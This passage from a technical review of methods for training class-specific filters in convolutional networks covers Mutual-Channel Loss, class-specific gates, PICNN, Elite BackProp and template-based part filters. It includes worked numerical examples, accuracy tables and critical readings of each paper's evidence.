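Nothing in the side loss prevents all ten cat filters from detecting the same ear. Chang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *The Devil is in the Channels*, add a counterforce in what they call Mutual-Channel Loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + μ × (L_dis − λ × L_div)

L_dis trains each group to identify its class. Like the side loss, it is a cross-entropy on group scores, but it pools in a different order. It first takes the highest activation among the class's filters at each position, then averages these values over the picture. At every training step it also switches off a random half of each group (one filter out of three, for instance), so that the group does not depend on a single filter.

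L_div spreads the group out. A softmax over positions turns each filter's feature map into shares that add up to 1. At each position the term takes the largest share within the group, adds these up over the picture, and averages the sums over all C classes:

L_div = (1/C) × Σ_c Σ_p max_j (share of filter j at position p)

Suppose a group has two filters and a picture has four positions. If both filters have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the largest shares at each position add up to 1. If the second filter has its 0.7 at a different position, they add up to 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6. The maximum sum is the number of filters in the group, and training increases the sum because the term has a minus sign in the total loss. The term applies to every group on every picture, so the car filters are pushed to respond at different positions even when the picture shows a cat. Limiting the term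 to the group of the correct class lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

Chang and colleagues set λ to 10 throughout. They set μ to 1.5 for networks that started from random weights and to 0.005 for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

### How much accuracy the terms added

Both later papers are about fine-grained classification, which means telling apart subcategories such as bird species. Their shared datasets cover 200 kinds of birds, 196 car models and 100 types of aircraft, and each dataset has about 6,000 to 8,000 training pictures. The table below gives accuracies in per cent for networks that all started from ImageNet weights.

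| Method | Network | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added term | VGG19 | 77.8 | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| Filter bank at two scales | VGG16 | 86.7 | 93.8 | 92.0 |
| Mutual-Channel Loss | VGG16 | 78.7 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| No added term | ResNet50 | 84.1 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| Filter bank | ResNet50 | 87.4 | 93.1 | 91.7 |
| Mutual-Channel Loss | ResNet50 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 92.6 |

With ResNet50 the gains range from 1.4 to 4.1 points. In the filter bank, only a small part of the gain comes from reserving filters for classes. Wang and colleagues retrained a single-scale VGG16 version on birds without some of its components. It reached 82.2% with neither the clustered starting weights nor the side loss, 84.4% with the starting weights alone, and 85.8% with both, so the side loss added 1.4 points. Part of that gain comes from the group scores, which also count toward the final prediction. When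 they were left out of the prediction, the full network reached 84.9%, so the better filters may account for only about half a point.

When the network started from random weights, Mutual-Channel Loss raised VGG16's accuracy from 28.5% to 66.0% on birds, and from 40.9% to 83.2% on a fourth dataset with 102 kinds of flowers and only 2,040 training pictures. But the ordinary network had clearly trained badly. A-softmax, a loss that separates classes by angle and reserves no filters, reached 60.8% on the same birds, though only 62.3% on the flowers. With ImageNet weights, as the table shows, VGG16 with Mutual-Channel Loss was only 0.9 points better on birds than an ordinary VGG19.

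The ablations of the loss are more informative. On birds, removing L_div lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 64.5%, and keeping all the filters switched on lowered it to 63.4%. Removing L_dis lowered it to 26.9%, which is worse than ordinary training, and accuracy also fell below ordinary training on the other three datasets. Almost all of the benefit thus came from training groups to identify classes, and spreading the filters out without that training reduced accuracy.

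Jiang and colleagues tested their ideal code on a wider range of tasks. It lowered the error of Lin and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 from 10.41% to 9.75% and raised VGG16's accuracy on Caltech101, a set of 101 object categories, from 92.5% to 93.7%. The largest gain was on ImageNet, where the accuracy of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, rose from 62.6% to 68.7%. That comparison is weak because their ordinary GoogLeNet had the correct class among its top five guesses only 85.5% of the time, compared with a published 89.9%. The added term raised this figure to 89.0%, so the term may mostly have made up for a poor training run.

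Any second loss might help, even without class groups. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues compare their method with a deeply supervised network, which attaches an ordinary classifier to every hidden layer and reserves no neurons. Its error was 9.78%, nearly the same as their method's. *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?* (2026) reports a parallel result for vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. An extra classification loss on a coarse first look at the picture raised a standard model's accuracy by 1.2 points on the same aircraft dataset but made almost no difference on birds.

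These results conflict with those of Leavitt and Morcos less than they seem to, because the group losses act only on late layers and give every class some filters. The losses also allow a filter to be used for other classes, as long as its group still scores well.

### What the papers show about the filters

None of the three papers reports a selectivity index or tests whether the network stops recognising a class when that class's filters are switched off. The evidence on the filters is mostly pictures. Wang and colleagues show the image patches that most activate some of their filters, including one for the Tesla Model S that responds to the car's tail. They also plot the average response of the whole filter bank to three car models and one bird species. Each plot peaks at the group reserved for that class, but the car plots have other peaks too. Wang and colleagues attribute these to similar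 models, such as the Audi A4 and A6, and to patterns that many cars share, such as the licence plates that one filter responded to.

In Chang and colleagues' heat maps, the three filters reserved for a bird species highlight different regions, such as the head, wings and feet. Without L_div, the three maps look alike. With six filters per class, some of the maps were redundant. A heat map of one bird can't show whether the same filter also responds to the heads of other species.

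In all three designs, the layers that make the prediction take input from every filter, so even a filter that responds only to cats can count as evidence for or against dogs. The groups only specify what the filters should detect. Anyone who wants to explain a prediction by pointing to a group therefore also has to check the classifier's weights, which determine how the network uses those filters.

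### A fixed budget and shared features

The number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of classes. At ten filters per class, 200 bird species need 2,000 filters and ImageNet would need 10,000. ResNet50's last layer has 2,048. Wang and colleagues avoid this limit by adding new filters. Chang and colleagues kept the 512 filters of the ImageNet-trained VGG16, so the first 88 bird species on the list got two filters each and the remaining 112 got three. They blame this shortage for the weak result on birds. When they trained from random weights with the same uneven split, accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 66.0% when every species had three filters.

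Accuracy on birds rose from 58.8% with one filter per species to 62.1% with two, peaked at three, and fell to 63.1% with six, probably because there were then more filters than useful parts to detect. The best number presumably varies from class to class, but an equal division gives a plain grey bird as many filters as one with a striking head, wings and tail. Jiang and colleagues made a small allowance for this by dividing the neurons equally and giving the few left over to the classes whose pictures varied most.

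Features that several classes share are harder to accommodate. If two species have the same beak, a filter for that beak belongs in both groups. If each filter can serve only one class, the network has to learn the beak twice or use some other feature for one of the species. Chang and colleagues tried letting the network learn which filters serve which class. Seven of the ten most important filters for the first bird species on the list were also among the top ten for the second, while the third species shared none of its top ten with either. Accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than with fixed groups.

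Assigning a shared filter to one class can also mislead people who rely on that assignment. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a filter with a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. Amplifying such filters to change a "dog" prediction to "cat" sometimes increased the network's confidence in "dog". Amplifying only filters whose strongest class was the target raised the success rate from 58.9% to 76.3%.

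A compromise is to reserve only some of the filters and let all classes share the rest, as Liang and colleagues did. Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, traces this arrangement to 2019 work by Amato and colleagues, who assigned each reserved filter to a single class.

### Fixed groups in every layer

Fixed groups of filters are also used in recent research on training networks without backpropagation, which passes gradients from the class scores down through all the layers. In the forward-forward algorithm, each layer learns from its own loss instead. Each layer therefore needs its own way to score the classes, and one version of the algorithm uses reserved groups of filters for this. Papachristodoulou and colleagues introduced this version in 2024, and *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) also uses it. The loss is nearly the same as the side loss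 of Wang and colleagues, but it uses average activations over the picture instead of the highest activations.

*HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) reserves groups of filters for classes in all 17 layers of a network. In the early layers, it merges the groups of similar classes, and each layer only has to tell the merged groups apart. The merged groups become smaller with depth, until the last layer has to separate every class. Merging raised accuracy by 7.0 points on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. With a further term that pulls pictures of the same class together, the network reached 70.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet20 of the same size. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of filters still grows with the number of classes, which makes very large label sets difficult.

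Loverich assigns every filter in every layer to a fixed class and trains the network without gradients. When the network makes a mistake, or is right by too small a margin, the learning rule strengthens the connections into the correct class's filters and weakens those into the filters of the highest-scoring wrong class.

Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment*, object that fixing the groups means assuming every class needs the same number of filters, and makes it harder for classes to share features. Their network learns the assignment during training and reached 63.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.1% for an earlier forward-forward network with fixed groups. But they also changed the pooling and the normalisation, so the learned assignment may not account for all of the improvement. Yao and colleagues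 started from the same earlier network, kept its fixed groups and scored higher than 63.5%, though they trained for much longer and altered the training images more heavily.

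## Letting the network learn which filters belong to which class

With fixed groups, the designer must decide in advance how many filters each class needs and which classes may share them. Liang and colleagues' method, Class-Specific Gate training, learns both during training. It adds a gate matrix with one row per class and one column per filter of the last convolutional layer. A gate of 1 lets a filter's activation through when the picture belongs to that row's class, a gate of 0 blocks it, and a gate in between scales it down. Gradient descent adjusts the gates along with the filters.

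Suppose a network with three classes and four filters has reached these gates partway through training:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Filter 1 belongs mainly to cats, filter 2 mainly to dogs and filter 3 only to cars, while cats and dogs share filter 4.

### One gated forward pass

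A training picture can take two paths through the network. On the standard path, the network computes the class scores from the unchanged activations of all the filters. On the gated path, it takes the row of the gate matrix for the picture's true label and multiplies each feature map by its gate in that row before computing the scores. Both paths use the same filters and the same final weights.

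In this example, a picture of a cat produces pooled activations of 2, 2, 0 and 2 for filters 1 to 4. Filter 1 has a weight of +1 for cat, filter 2 has +1 for dog, filter 3 has +1 for car, and filter 4 has +0.5 for both cat and dog. All other weights are zero.

| Path | Activations after the gates | Scores (cat, dog, car) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2, 2, 0, 2 | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
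| Gated | 2, 1, 0, 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

On the standard path, filter 2 responds to the picture as strongly as filter 1, so the network can't classify it as a cat or a dog. The gated path halves filter 2's response, so cat gets the higher score.

Liang and colleagues define their goal by comparing the paths. They call filters ideally class-specific if each filter's gate can be 1 for a single class and 0 for all others with little change in how well the network classifies. In an entangled network, such gates would worsen classification by blocking necessary filters.

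### The loss and the bound on sharing

Requiring exactly one open gate per filter causes two problems. It rules out shared features, and gates that are either on or off have no useful gradient. Liang and colleagues therefore allow any gate value from 0 to 1, require each filter's largest gate to be exactly 1, and limit the sum of all the gates:

total loss = cross-entropy on the standard path + λ₁ × cross-entropy on the gated path + λ₂ × d(sum of gates, g)

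Here g is the bound on the sum, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two added terms. The function d is zero while the sum stays below g and grows with the excess above g. The gates in the example sum to 5.5, so with g = 5 the excess is 0.5.

Without the bound, the network could open every gate, and the gated path would repeat the standard one. The rule about the largest gate prevents the opposite failure, in which the network meets the bound by shutting some filters off for every class. This rule also makes the sum at least the number of filters, so g must be at least that large. Dividing g by the number of filters gives roughly the average number of classes each filter may serve.

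### Updating the gates

A gate's gradient is the filter's activation multiplied by the effect of that activation on the loss. On the gated path, the gradients for the cat picture's three scores are −0.29, 0.26 and 0.04. Filter 1 adds only to the cat score, so the gradient for its cat gate is 2 × −0.29 ≈ −0.59. Filter 2 adds only to the dog score, so the gradient for its cat gate is 2 × 0.26 = 0.52. Training therefore opens the first gate further and closes the second.

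With a step size of 0.1, λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 and d equal to the excess itself, the update has three parts:

1. The gradient step raises filter 1's cat gate from 1 to 1.05 and lowers filter 2's cat gate from 0.5 to 0.44. The penalty for exceeding the bound also takes 0.01 off every open gate.
2. Rescaling divides each filter's column by its largest gate. Filter 1's cat gate returns to 1, and its dog gate, which the penalty had lowered to 0.19, drops to 0.18.
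3. Clipping sets any gate below 0 to 0 and any gate above 1 to 1.

Afterwards the gates sum to 5.42 instead of 5.5. In real training, the gradient averages over a minibatch, so each row's update depends on all the pictures of its class in the batch.

The same gradient also changes the filters and the final weights. Training on the full loss at every step converged poorly. Most filters are blocked on the gated path, so its gradient is much weaker than the standard path's. Liang and colleagues instead alternate the paths by epoch. On CIFAR-10, one epoch in three used the gated path and its bound, and the other two used ordinary cross-entropy. Accuracy fluctuated with the alternation at first, but ended slightly higher than with the joint loss.

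At test time the network has no true label to select a row with, so only the standard path runs. The finished classifier is therefore an ordinary network with no extra computation. Without the gates, any filter can affect the score of any class, so specificity has to come from what the filters have learned.

### How a closed gate affects a filter

The gated path can't directly train filter 2 not to respond to cats, because a gate of 0 blocks the gradient as well as the activation. Once filter 2's cat gate is closed, the gated epochs don't change its response to cat pictures.

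The loss suggests that filters become class-specific in a less direct way. During gated epochs, filter 2 affects the class scores mainly on dog pictures, so the network learns to count it as evidence for dogs. During the next standard epoch, its response to a cat raises the dog score. For the cat picture above, the gradient for filter 2 on the standard path is 0.49, so training weakens that response. If this is right, the gated epochs determine which class each filter counts towards, and the standard epochs remove its responses to other classes.

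Measurements on the trained ResNet20 show that the filters' responses matched their gates. Liang and colleagues plotted the mutual information between each filter and each class, and the largest values fell almost exactly where the gates were open. They also averaged the filters' activations over the correctly classified pictures of each class. The resulting vector was closer in direction to that class's row of gates than to any other class's.

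For misclassified pictures the match was much weaker, and the activations for cars resembled the gates for trucks. Liang and colleagues suggest that filters shared between similar classes cause the mistakes. But a picture of a car that strongly activates the truck filters is likely to be labelled a truck whether or not the classes share any filters, so this result doesn't identify the cause.

### Accuracy and specificity

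Liang and colleagues trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on ImageNet, both from random starting weights. The last column of the table shows the average sum of a filter's gates, which is 1 if every filter belongs to exactly one class.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Mutual information score | Gates per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.69% | 0.112 | |
| CIFAR-10 | Gated | 91.92% | 0.160 | 1.0 |
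| ImageNet | Standard | 69.76% | 0.551 | |
| ImageNet | Gated | 67.84% | 0.626 | 1.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the mutual information score rose from about a third of its maximum to about half. The network with gating classified 23 more of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, a gain that could easily be chance, so gating seems to have done no harm there.

The ImageNet result contradicts the paper's claim that the filters became class-specific without losing accuracy. Accuracy fell by 1.92 points, which means about 960 more errors on the 50,000 pictures in the standard test, far more than chance would explain. The layer had only 512 filters for 1,000 classes, which probably contributed to the drop. The ImageNet mutual information scores are hard to interpret because the standard network's score is also above the theoretical maximum.

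In a third experiment, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet152 on crops of six kinds of animals from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Gating raised accuracy from 84.47% to 85.18%, which is about 12 more correct answers on the 1,700 test pictures, and also raised the mutual information score. The comparison may not have been entirely fair, since one version of the paper describes freezing different layers in the two networks.

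The CIFAR-10 network also had less room to share filters between classes than the method's description suggests. The paper's stated range for the gates implies that g, the bound on their sum, was 64, the same as the number of filters. Because each filter's largest gate was fixed at 1, no filter could keep a second class without exceeding the bound. The ImageNet bound was much looser and allowed an average of 100 classes per filter. The average still ended at 1.6, because the repeated rescaling tends to shrink a filter's smaller gates.

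### Fixed gates and uncorrelated filters

To find out how gated networks typically divide their filters, Liang and colleagues examined 20 gated ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10. Each class tended to have about six filters to itself, and about four filters served several classes. Some of these networks presumably had a looser bound, since otherwise no filters would have been shared. The researchers then fixed the gates in this pattern for the ResNet20 whose filter weights they compared.

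CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, and the networks learned to give each class about as many filters as an even split would have. Learning the assignment may matter more when some classes vary much more than others, but this experiment can't show that.

Only filters of the same class had strongly correlated weights, so a plot of the correlations between all pairs of filters shows one block per class along the diagonal. In ordinary networks, the correlated pairs were scattered across the plot. Liang and colleagues also took the filters that each class activated most strongly and averaged the similarity between filters from different classes. Gating roughly halved this average in ResNet20 and AlexNet.

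The reduction is better evidence than the low values themselves, because unrelated filters have a cosine similarity near zero by default. A filter in the last layer of ResNet20 has 576 weights, and two random lists of 576 numbers typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

Liang and colleagues explain the effect of gating in *Appendix for Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*. A dog filter should hardly respond to cats, so the product w · x of its weights w and a patch x should be close to zero for every patch typical of cats. This makes its weights roughly perpendicular to these patches. A cat filter should respond to the same patches as strongly as possible, so its weights should point along them. The two filters are therefore roughly perpendicular to each other.

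This argument holds exactly only if the patterns for the two classes don't overlap. Suppose cat patches point in the direction (1, 0) and dog patches in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A dog filter with weights (0, 1) gives 0 on cats and 0.8 on dogs. A cat filter with weights (1, 0) is perpendicular to it but still gives 0.6 on dogs. To give 0 on dogs, the cat filter would need weights such as (0.8, −0.6), which have a cosine similarity of −0.6 with the dog filter. Two fully class-specific filters for classes that look alike should therefore point partly away from each other, so uncorrelated weights don't prove that the filters don't respond to each other's classes.

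A test on the activations gives more direct support. Liang and colleagues clustered pictures by their pooled activations, without using the labels. The average activations in each cluster almost reproduced the fixed gate matrix. Clusters from an ordinary network showed no such groups of filters.

### When the label gives away the answer

The gated path's weakness is that the true label decides which filters pass. Suppose all four filters in the example give an activation of 2 for every picture. With the cat row of gates, the scores are 3, 2 and 0. With the dog row they are 1.2, 2.8 and 0, and with the car row they are 0, 0 and 2. The gated path labels every picture correctly even though the filters' activations don't depend on the picture. A low loss on this path is therefore not evidence of class-specific filters.

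Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *PICNN* with their own version of the two paths. When the true label picked the filters, the loss on the restricted path quickly fell to zero. Training on the standard path reduces the problem, because filters whose output doesn't depend on the picture can't classify anything there, and the filters of Liang and colleagues did learn to tell classes apart on CIFAR-10. But the shortcut means that training does less to make filters specialise.

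Guo and colleagues choose the row by drawing one class at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. If the standard path gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for car, the restricted path uses the cat filters 67% of the time, the dog filters 24% and the car filters 9%. As the network gets better, the drawn class matches the true one more often. The restricted path still has to predict the true label, so a wrong draw usually raises the loss.

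### Sampling a cluster of filters for each class

PICNN has the same two paths, but minimises both losses at every step:

total loss = cross-entropy with all filters + λ × cross-entropy with only the chosen class's filters

Guo and colleagues set λ to 2. Instead of gates, they use a matrix of probabilities that the network learns. For each picture and each filter, they draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no larger than the filter's probability for the chosen class, the filter joins that class's cluster and passes its whole feature map. Otherwise the path blocks the map completely. A filter with a probability of 0.3 for cats takes part in about 30% of the passes that use the cat cluster.

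Each class has its own cluster of filters, but a filter can be in more than one cluster because the draws for different classes are independent. A filter with high probabilities for both cats and dogs will usually be in both clusters. The loss also has no counterpart to the bound g, so it doesn't directly penalise assigning a filter to many classes.

A yes-or-no draw has no useful gradient, so Guo and colleagues rewrite the result as

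z = p + η

where z is 1 if the filter passes and 0 if not, p is its probability, and η makes up the difference. With p = 0.3, η is 0.7 when the filter passes and −0.3 when it doesn't. The backward step treats η as a constant, so raising p by 0.01 counts as raising z by 0.01. They apply the same trick to the random choice of class.

They prefer this to Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces a random choice with a smooth approximation, arguing that the approximation introduces bias. But treating η as constant is also an approximation, because the random number is compared with p, which makes η depend on p. It would give the right gradient on average if the loss changed linearly between z = 0 and z = 1, which it generally doesn't.

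### How PICNN compares with earlier methods

Guo and colleagues compared PICNN with standard training and two earlier methods, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet18 for all four. The earlier methods were Class-Specific Gate training and the one from *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). The latter trains filters to represent consistent object parts or image regions but doesn't assign them to classes. The datasets were CIFAR-10, the six animal classes in PASCAL VOC, and STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 labelled training images. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the mutual information score.

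| Training | CIFAR-10 | Six animals | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2%, 0.191 | 78.2%, 0.203 | 89.5%, 0.148 |
| Compositional | 95.5%, 0.067 | 75.4%, 0.140 | 87.1%, 0.052 |
| Class-Specific Gate | 83.0%, 0.132 | 78.1%, 0.148 | 88.8%, 0.115 |
| PICNN | 95.1%, 0.243 | 80.0%, 0.246 | 89.6%, 0.224 |

PICNN had the highest mutual information score on all three datasets, and its accuracy was about equal to that of standard training or better. The gate method lowered the mutual information score on every dataset, although Liang and colleagues had found that it raised the score. It also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 points.

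The two papers' results can't both be typical of the gate method. Liang and colleagues reached 91.92% on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network and no pretraining, so the re-run probably used poor settings for this method. It may also be that the method works only when settings such as the share of gated epochs fall within a narrow range. Each paper compared its own method with alternatives, and neither result is an independent replication.

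Guo and colleagues also measured accuracy using only the class's cluster of filters, and using only the filters outside it. On CIFAR-10, PICNN's ResNet18 reached 94.8% with the cluster alone and 33.3% without it. The standard network got 58.8% and 95.0%, but it is a weak baseline because its clusters came from a random matrix. Choosing the filters with the highest mean activation for each class would have been a fairer test. The high accuracy from the cluster alone may also come partly from the test procedure. If testing uses the network's own prediction to select the cluster, as training does, the choice of cluster already provides most of the answer.

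Accuracy without the cluster is therefore more informative, and it varied a lot. AlexNet on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.5% to 18.8%. EfficientNet-B0, a more recent design, dropped only from 94.0% to 87.3% on the six animals, so the filters outside the cluster were enough to classify most of the animal images correctly.

On CIFAR-10, Gumbel-Softmax gave 95.0% accuracy with all filters, 94.6% with the cluster alone, and a mutual information score of 0.240, all almost the same as with PICNN's own sampling. But accuracy without the cluster was 91.0% with Gumbel-Softmax and 33.3% with PICNN's sampling. A layer can therefore score well on the first three measures even when its other filters duplicate enough of the cluster's information that the network doesn't depend on the cluster.

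### More classes and other networks

PICNN lowered accuracy on datasets with more classes. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 61.9% to 55.5% on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method doesn't compromise a network's ability to classify. They normally give the layer 12.8 filters per class. If they kept that ratio for Tiny ImageNet, the layer had 2,560 filters, so a simple shortage of filters can't explain the loss.

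The filters became more specific on both datasets. The mutual information score rose from 0.020 to 0.026 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.010 to 0.017 on Tiny ImageNet. The maximum possible score is very low with so many classes, and the score on Tiny ImageNet rose from about a third of that maximum to just over half. Without the class's cluster, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was only 8.2%.

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on the three smaller datasets with five other convolutional networks. Across these networks and ResNet18, PICNN changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +3.7 percentage points. It raised the mutual information score in 17 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, the exception being the 11-layer network VGG-11 on STL-10. On CIFAR-10, PICNN also kept its advantage over standard training as the number of filters per class varied from one to about 26.

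They also applied it to a vision transformer, which has no convolutional filters in its later layers but produces features that can be assigned to classes in the same way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 80% and the mutual information score rose from 0.066 to 0.096. Accuracy without the cluster fell to 3.9%. The method can therefore work outside convolutional networks, although 80% is well below what the convolutional networks reached on the same images. The extra path added at most 5% to the computation.

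### Letting activations choose the filters

Training can also choose each class's filters without any gates. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp* (2021), keep a running total of every filter's activation for each class. The K filters with the highest totals form the class's "elite", and an added term penalises the others whenever they respond to that class:

penalty = activation × (filter's total for the class / total of the K-th ranked filter)

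If K = 1 and three filters have totals of 10, 8 and 1 for cats, the first has no penalty. The second has a penalty of 0.8 for each unit of activation on a cat picture, and the third only 0.1. The penalty per unit is therefore highest for filters that just missed the elite. A filter can be in the elite of several classes. Kasioumis and colleagues want this because a tree detector, for example, is useful for recognising both forest roads and highways. The true label determines the penalty but isn't used to compute the class scores, so it can't reveal the answer as it does on a gated path.

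They fine-tuned VGG16 on the six PASCAL VOC animals, and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 89.2%. Two methods that make activations sparse without using classes reached about 92%, so choosing filters by class doesn't seem to explain the gain. The benefit was clearer when they replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with a decision tree that checks only whether each filter in that layer is active. The tree's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 71.5%, and it used 26 different filters instead of 54.

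This approach has continued in research on turning networks into readable rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still presents elite filters as a way to get smaller sets of rules. But rules need yes-or-no inputs, and turning continuous activations into yes or no after training discards information. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, therefore train the filters to be nearly on or off from the start. They choose K filters per class, either those with the highest total activations or a random set. An S-shaped curve converts the strength of each feature map to a value s between 0 and 1, and the added term is

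−ln(s) for filters chosen for the picture's class, and −ln(1 − s) for all others

averaged over filters and pictures. On a cat picture, a cat filter with s = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum before averaging, while a dog filter with the same value adds 2.30. Unlike a closed gate, this term directly pushes down a filter's response to the wrong class.

The new rules were 9% more accurate on average than rules from a network trained with Elite BackProp, and the rule sets were 53% smaller. The new rules' accuracy was within 3% of the original network's. The random version effectively returns to fixed groups, except that two classes can be assigned the same filter.

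## Tying each filter to one object part of one class

A class-specific filter can still respond to several parts of an object. To train it to detect a single part, the added loss term has to depend on where in the picture the filter responds. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) therefore applies a loss to each filter's whole feature map. The loss encourages the map to have a single compact peak, wherever the part appears, on pictures of the filter's own class and to stay blank on pictures of other classes. Training needs only the usual class labels, so nobody has to mark parts such as heads or paws.

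### One template for each position

For a feature map of n by n positions, the method uses n² templates. Each is a grid of numbers that describes an ideal map with its peak at one position. At a distance of d steps from the peak, counting horizontal and vertical steps, the template's value is

t = τ × max(1 − β × d / n, −1)

In the version published in 2018, Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.5/n² and β to 4. On a 3 by 3 map, τ is 0.5/9. The template for a peak in the top left corner then has these values, in multiples of τ:

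| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Middle | −1/3 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A feature map's score against a template is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the template's value at the same position. A single activation of 9 in the top left corner scores 9 × 0.5/9 = 0.5 against this template. A second activation of 9 in the opposite corner lowers the score to 0. If the second activation were right next to the first, the score would be 0.33.

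There is also a negative template for pictures that don't contain the part. Its value is −τ everywhere, so a blank map scores 0 and any activation lowers the score. The map with one peak scores −0.5 against it, and the map with two peaks scores −1.

The peak can be wider on larger maps. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 normally has maps of 14 by 14 positions. With β = 4, a template that peaks near the middle is positive within three steps of the peak, which covers 25 of the 196 positions, and reaches its minimum at seven steps.

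### The loss as mutual information

The scores are turned into probabilities by

p(x | T) = e^(score of map x against template T) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponentials over all training maps. The loss for one filter is minus the mutual information between its maps and the templates:

filter loss = −Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x | T) × ln(p(x | T) / p(x))

Here p(T) is the prior probability of a template, and p(x) is the average of p(x | T) over the templates. With the published settings, all n² + 1 templates have the same prior probability, which is one tenth for a 3 by 3 map. The loss is lowest when every map clearly fits one template and the maps are spread over all the templates.

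Suppose a filter has ten feature maps, of which one is blank and the other nine each have a single peak in a different one of the nine positions. This is the ideal pattern, and the mutual information could be as high as ln 10, or 2.30 nats. But it is only 0.05 nats when the peaks have a height of 9, and 2.21 when they have a height of 90. Unlike the selectivity index, this loss depends on the strength of the activations, so higher peaks alone can lower it.

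Zhang and colleagues rewrite the loss to separate two effects:

filter loss = constant + uncertainty about whether the part is present + (probability that it is present × uncertainty about where it is)

Both uncertainties are entropies, averaged over the maps. Suppose that, for one map, the negative template has a probability of 0.2 and two positions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The total uncertainty is 0.95 nats. Of this, 0.50 is about whether the part is present, which has a probability of 0.8. The remaining 0.45 is about where the part is. If it is present, the two positions have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.56, and this is weighted by 0.8. Reducing the uncertainty about presence makes the filter either clearly active or clearly silent, and reducing the uncertainty about position confines its activity to one region.

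The paper's main text omits a minus sign from the gradient and the second entropy, though the derivation in the appendix requires it. Implementing the gradient as printed would train the filters in the wrong direction.

### How a filter gets its class

The paper says the first of these uncertainties is what ties a filter to a single class, but the loss contains no class labels. A filter with a clear peak on every cat and dog, and a blank map on every car, would also have a low loss. The classes enter only through a shortcut the method uses to compute the gradient.

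The method assigns each filter to the class whose pictures activate it most on average. For a picture of that class, the target is the template centred on the map's strongest activation; for any other picture, it is the negative template. The method ignores all the other templates, on the grounds that the target fits far better after the first few epochs. The gradient at each position is then proportional to the target template's value there. If the peak is in the top left corner, training strengthens it, weakens its two neighbours by a third as much, and weakens all other activations by as much as it strengthens the peak. On a picture of another class, training weakens all activations equally.

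These directions hold only if the map fits its target better than it fits the templates on average. Otherwise the sign of the gradient flips. If a cat filter responds strongly to a dog, its map fits the negative template badly, so according to the derivation in the appendix, the filter loss will slightly strengthen that response. Cross-entropy may still weaken it, but the filter loss reliably weakens responses to other classes only where they are already weak.

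Like the selectivity index, the loss has no term that spreads the filters across the classes. As in Elite BackProp, the network computes the class scores without the true label, so the label can't leak into them.

### Masks on the forward pass

A mask layer also uses the templates. It finds the strongest activation in each feature map, multiplies the map by the template centred there, and replaces negative results with zero. In the 3 by 3 example, the first peak becomes 0.5 and the second becomes zero. The network applies these masks in both training and testing, so they remove a second active region even if the filter still responds to it after training. The layer never uses the negative template, because the label is unknown at test time, so the masks don't stop a filter from activating on pictures of other classes.

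Zhang and colleagues also added a convolutional layer above the network's last one and applied the masks and the loss to both. Comparing their networks with unmodified ones therefore doesn't show whether an improvement comes from the extra layer, the masks or the loss.

### Does the filter find a part, and is it the same part?

The experiments used AlexNet, VGG-16 and its shallower relatives VGG-M and VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks because the shortcuts between layers usually mix patterns from different filters in one feature map. Their main dataset was VOC Part, which has outlines of body parts for the six PASCAL VOC animals. They also used 30 kinds of animals from ImageNet and the 200 bird species from the fine-grained experiments. In single-class tasks, a network had to tell pictures of one kind of animal from other pictures, and in multi-class tasks it had to choose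 among 6 or 30 kinds.

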